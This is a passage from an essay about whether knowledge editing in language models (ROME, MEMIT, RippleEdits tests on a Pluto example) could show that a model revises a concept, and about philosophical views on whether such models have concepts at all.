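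The agents are therefore a working model of the word hypothesis, but they are not evidence that learning works this way in systems that are free to change. To test this, an experimenter could let the whole network learn "slithy" for frogs and then make two copies. She would train one to apply the label to ships as well, and keep training the other with the old label. If the first copy's activations for frogs and ships became more alike than the second's, the label would have changed the categories. She could also have each copy pick the odd one out of three unlabelled photographs, to see whether the change affected anything besides naming.

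### Editing a fact in a language model

A language model learns to predict text, and researchers can change what it says about a single subject without retraining it, which they call knowledge editing. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews the main methods. One of the best known, ROME, dates from 2022 and treats part of the network as a memory that returns a value for each key. In simplified form, k is the list of activations that stands for a subject such as Pluto, W is a grid of weights, and Wk is what the memory returns. The edit adds something to it:

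W′k = Wk + u(a·k)

Researchers choose the list a so that a·k is large when k stands for Pluto and close to zero for most other subjects. They choose u to turn the old answer into the new one. A later method, MEMIT, spreads related edits across several layers.

Suppose a model classes Pluto as a planet, and researchers edit it to complete "Pluto is a" with "dwarf planet". Traditionally, they would check that the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and its paraphrases, and that its answers about unrelated subjects stay the same. A model could pass these checks and still say there are nine planets. RippleEdits, released in 2024, tests for such inconsistencies. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the six RippleEdits criteria, which the table illustrates with invented questions.

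| Criterion | Question | Answer if the edit worked properly |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | How many planets orbit the sun? | Eight |
| Compositionality I | Is Pluto in the same class as Ceres? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | What kind of body did Clyde Tombaugh discover in 1930? | A dwarf planet |
| Subject aliasing | What kind of body has the catalogue number 134340? | A dwarf planet |
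| Preservation | Is Pluto also a Kuiper belt object? | Yes, as before |
| Relation specificity | What is Pluto's largest moon? | Charon, as before |

Success on the edited prompt is often weak evidence that an edit works elsewhere. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that QAEdit, a 2025 test, showed edits can become less reliable with natural questions, free-form answers, or successive edits. Comparing methods is also difficult. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tried 100 edits and scored the six criteria only for those that passed an initial check, so each score covers a different set of edits. The paper draws no strong conclusion about related knowledge.

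*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that training models to reason in words, step by step, about an edited fact outperforms earlier methods on paraphrases and on questions that take several steps. It also reports that accuracy stays above 80 per cent even across languages. Such reasoning may resemble deliberately classifying a sparrow as a dinosaur. The model might give the old answer again when it has to respond without reasoning first.

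### What pictures and actions would add

If an edit made in English also changes the model's answers in Spanish, it has changed more than a response to one English word. But both answers are words, as is everything else that goes into or comes out of a text-only model. A thorough revision of a word's meaning would affect other answers in the same way as a change of concept. If "planet" now covers only eight bodies, then there are eight planets, Pluto is not one, and Tombaugh did not discover one. Consistent answers across many questions can therefore show that an edit was thorough, but not that it changed more than the meaning of "planet" and its translations.

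Some models also take in pictures, and some control a computer or a robot. An experimenter could test one of these with the unlabelled diagrams of clear and crowded orbits. She would start with a model that groups small round bodies on crowded orbits with the planets, and edit only its verbal classification of Pluto. Then she would show it several examples of diagrams being sorted into two trays, without written instructions, and have it move a new diagram into one of the trays.

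If the model's answers changed but its placements didn't, the edit probably changed only the word. If the placements changed too, the model might still be naming the diagrams internally, as people can. The model can't rehearse digits to prevent this, but the experimenter could weaken the activations that represent the word "planet" and see whether the old grouping came back. As a control, she would weaken those for an unrelated word by the same amount. She would also need to know which parts of the model the edit could reach, since an unchanged part would keep its old grouping whatever happened to the words.

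### Whether these systems have concepts

All this assumes that the models have concepts to revise. Many philosophers think that having a concept involves intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief that Pluto is cold is about Pluto, but a pattern of activations that merely tends to accompany the word "Pluto" may not be about anything.

*Not cheating on the Turing Test* (Alberts, 2020) describes a related dispute over whether a machine could replicate human language use or only mimic it. Some researchers have argued that statistical methods will eventually be enough. Others hold that words must be grounded in what speakers perceive and do, and that our concepts depend partly on our having human bodies. Alberts finds that a strong version of this requirement poses practical and theoretical problems for machines, and considers how robots might meet a weaker one.

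Some views hold that something is a concept because of its role inside the system, including the inferences it supports and the expectations it produces. On these views, a language model could have the concept of a planet without ever having seen one, and passing a revision test would be strong evidence that the concept had changed, as long as the test covered enough of its role. A model that called Pluto a dwarf planet but still counted nine planets would have changed only part of the role. Landes and Reuter's readers may likewise have changed only part of the role of their dinosaur concept.

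The usual objection to the internal-role view is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese questions, and answers so well that people outside think he speaks the language. He seems not to understand a word, even though the symbols have all the right connections to one another. A defender of the view can reply that the whole system understands although the man doesn't, or that real understanding also requires connections to perception and action. The second reply would make sorting diagrams a required part of the test.

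Other views require causal links to the world. A model trained on photographs has such links, since light from real dogs helped produce the pictures. A text-only model's links run through people who saw dogs and wrote about them. That may be enough if concepts can depend on a community, as Alf's concept of arthritis seems to. But Alf means to use the word as other people do and accepts correction when he doesn't. It is debatable whether a language model intends this or only produces text that resembles deference.

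On causal views, passing a revision test would show much less. If a model's use of "planet" is linked to planets through the speech community, an edit about Pluto may leave that link unchanged and alter only what Sawyer would call the model's conception. If the model has no such link, the edit only changes how it processes symbols that aren't about anything, even if its answers become consistent.

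Tying reference to past success, as in the theory Shea describes, doesn't settle the matter either. During training, a language model succeeds by predicting the next word. One could explain that success by patterns in text alone, or also by real planets, since the patterns exist because people were writing about them. A robot that had learned to fetch objects would be an easier case, because its success would depend on the objects.

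Evans sets a different requirement, that concepts recombine freely. Image models often combine familiar elements in new ways, but Saha and colleagues found failures after a concept was erased. A model that no longer drew a bird on request might still draw a red bird, as though "red bird" did not depend entirely on "bird". When a request mentioned a blue couch and a potted plant, the plant could come out blue. Unaltered models also mix up attributes this way, but it became more common after erasure.

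For someone who accepts this constraint, a revision test must include combinations that were not used in the edit. An edited model should stop treating Pluto as a planet when it compares planets by size, writes a story set on the outermost planet or imagines a solar system with one planet fewer. If it succeeds only with sentences close to those used in the edit, it has learned some new answers but not a concept it can use elsewhere. Success with new combinations would be good evidence that the edit changed a reusable part of the model, although someone who requires causal links could still doubt that this part was about planets.
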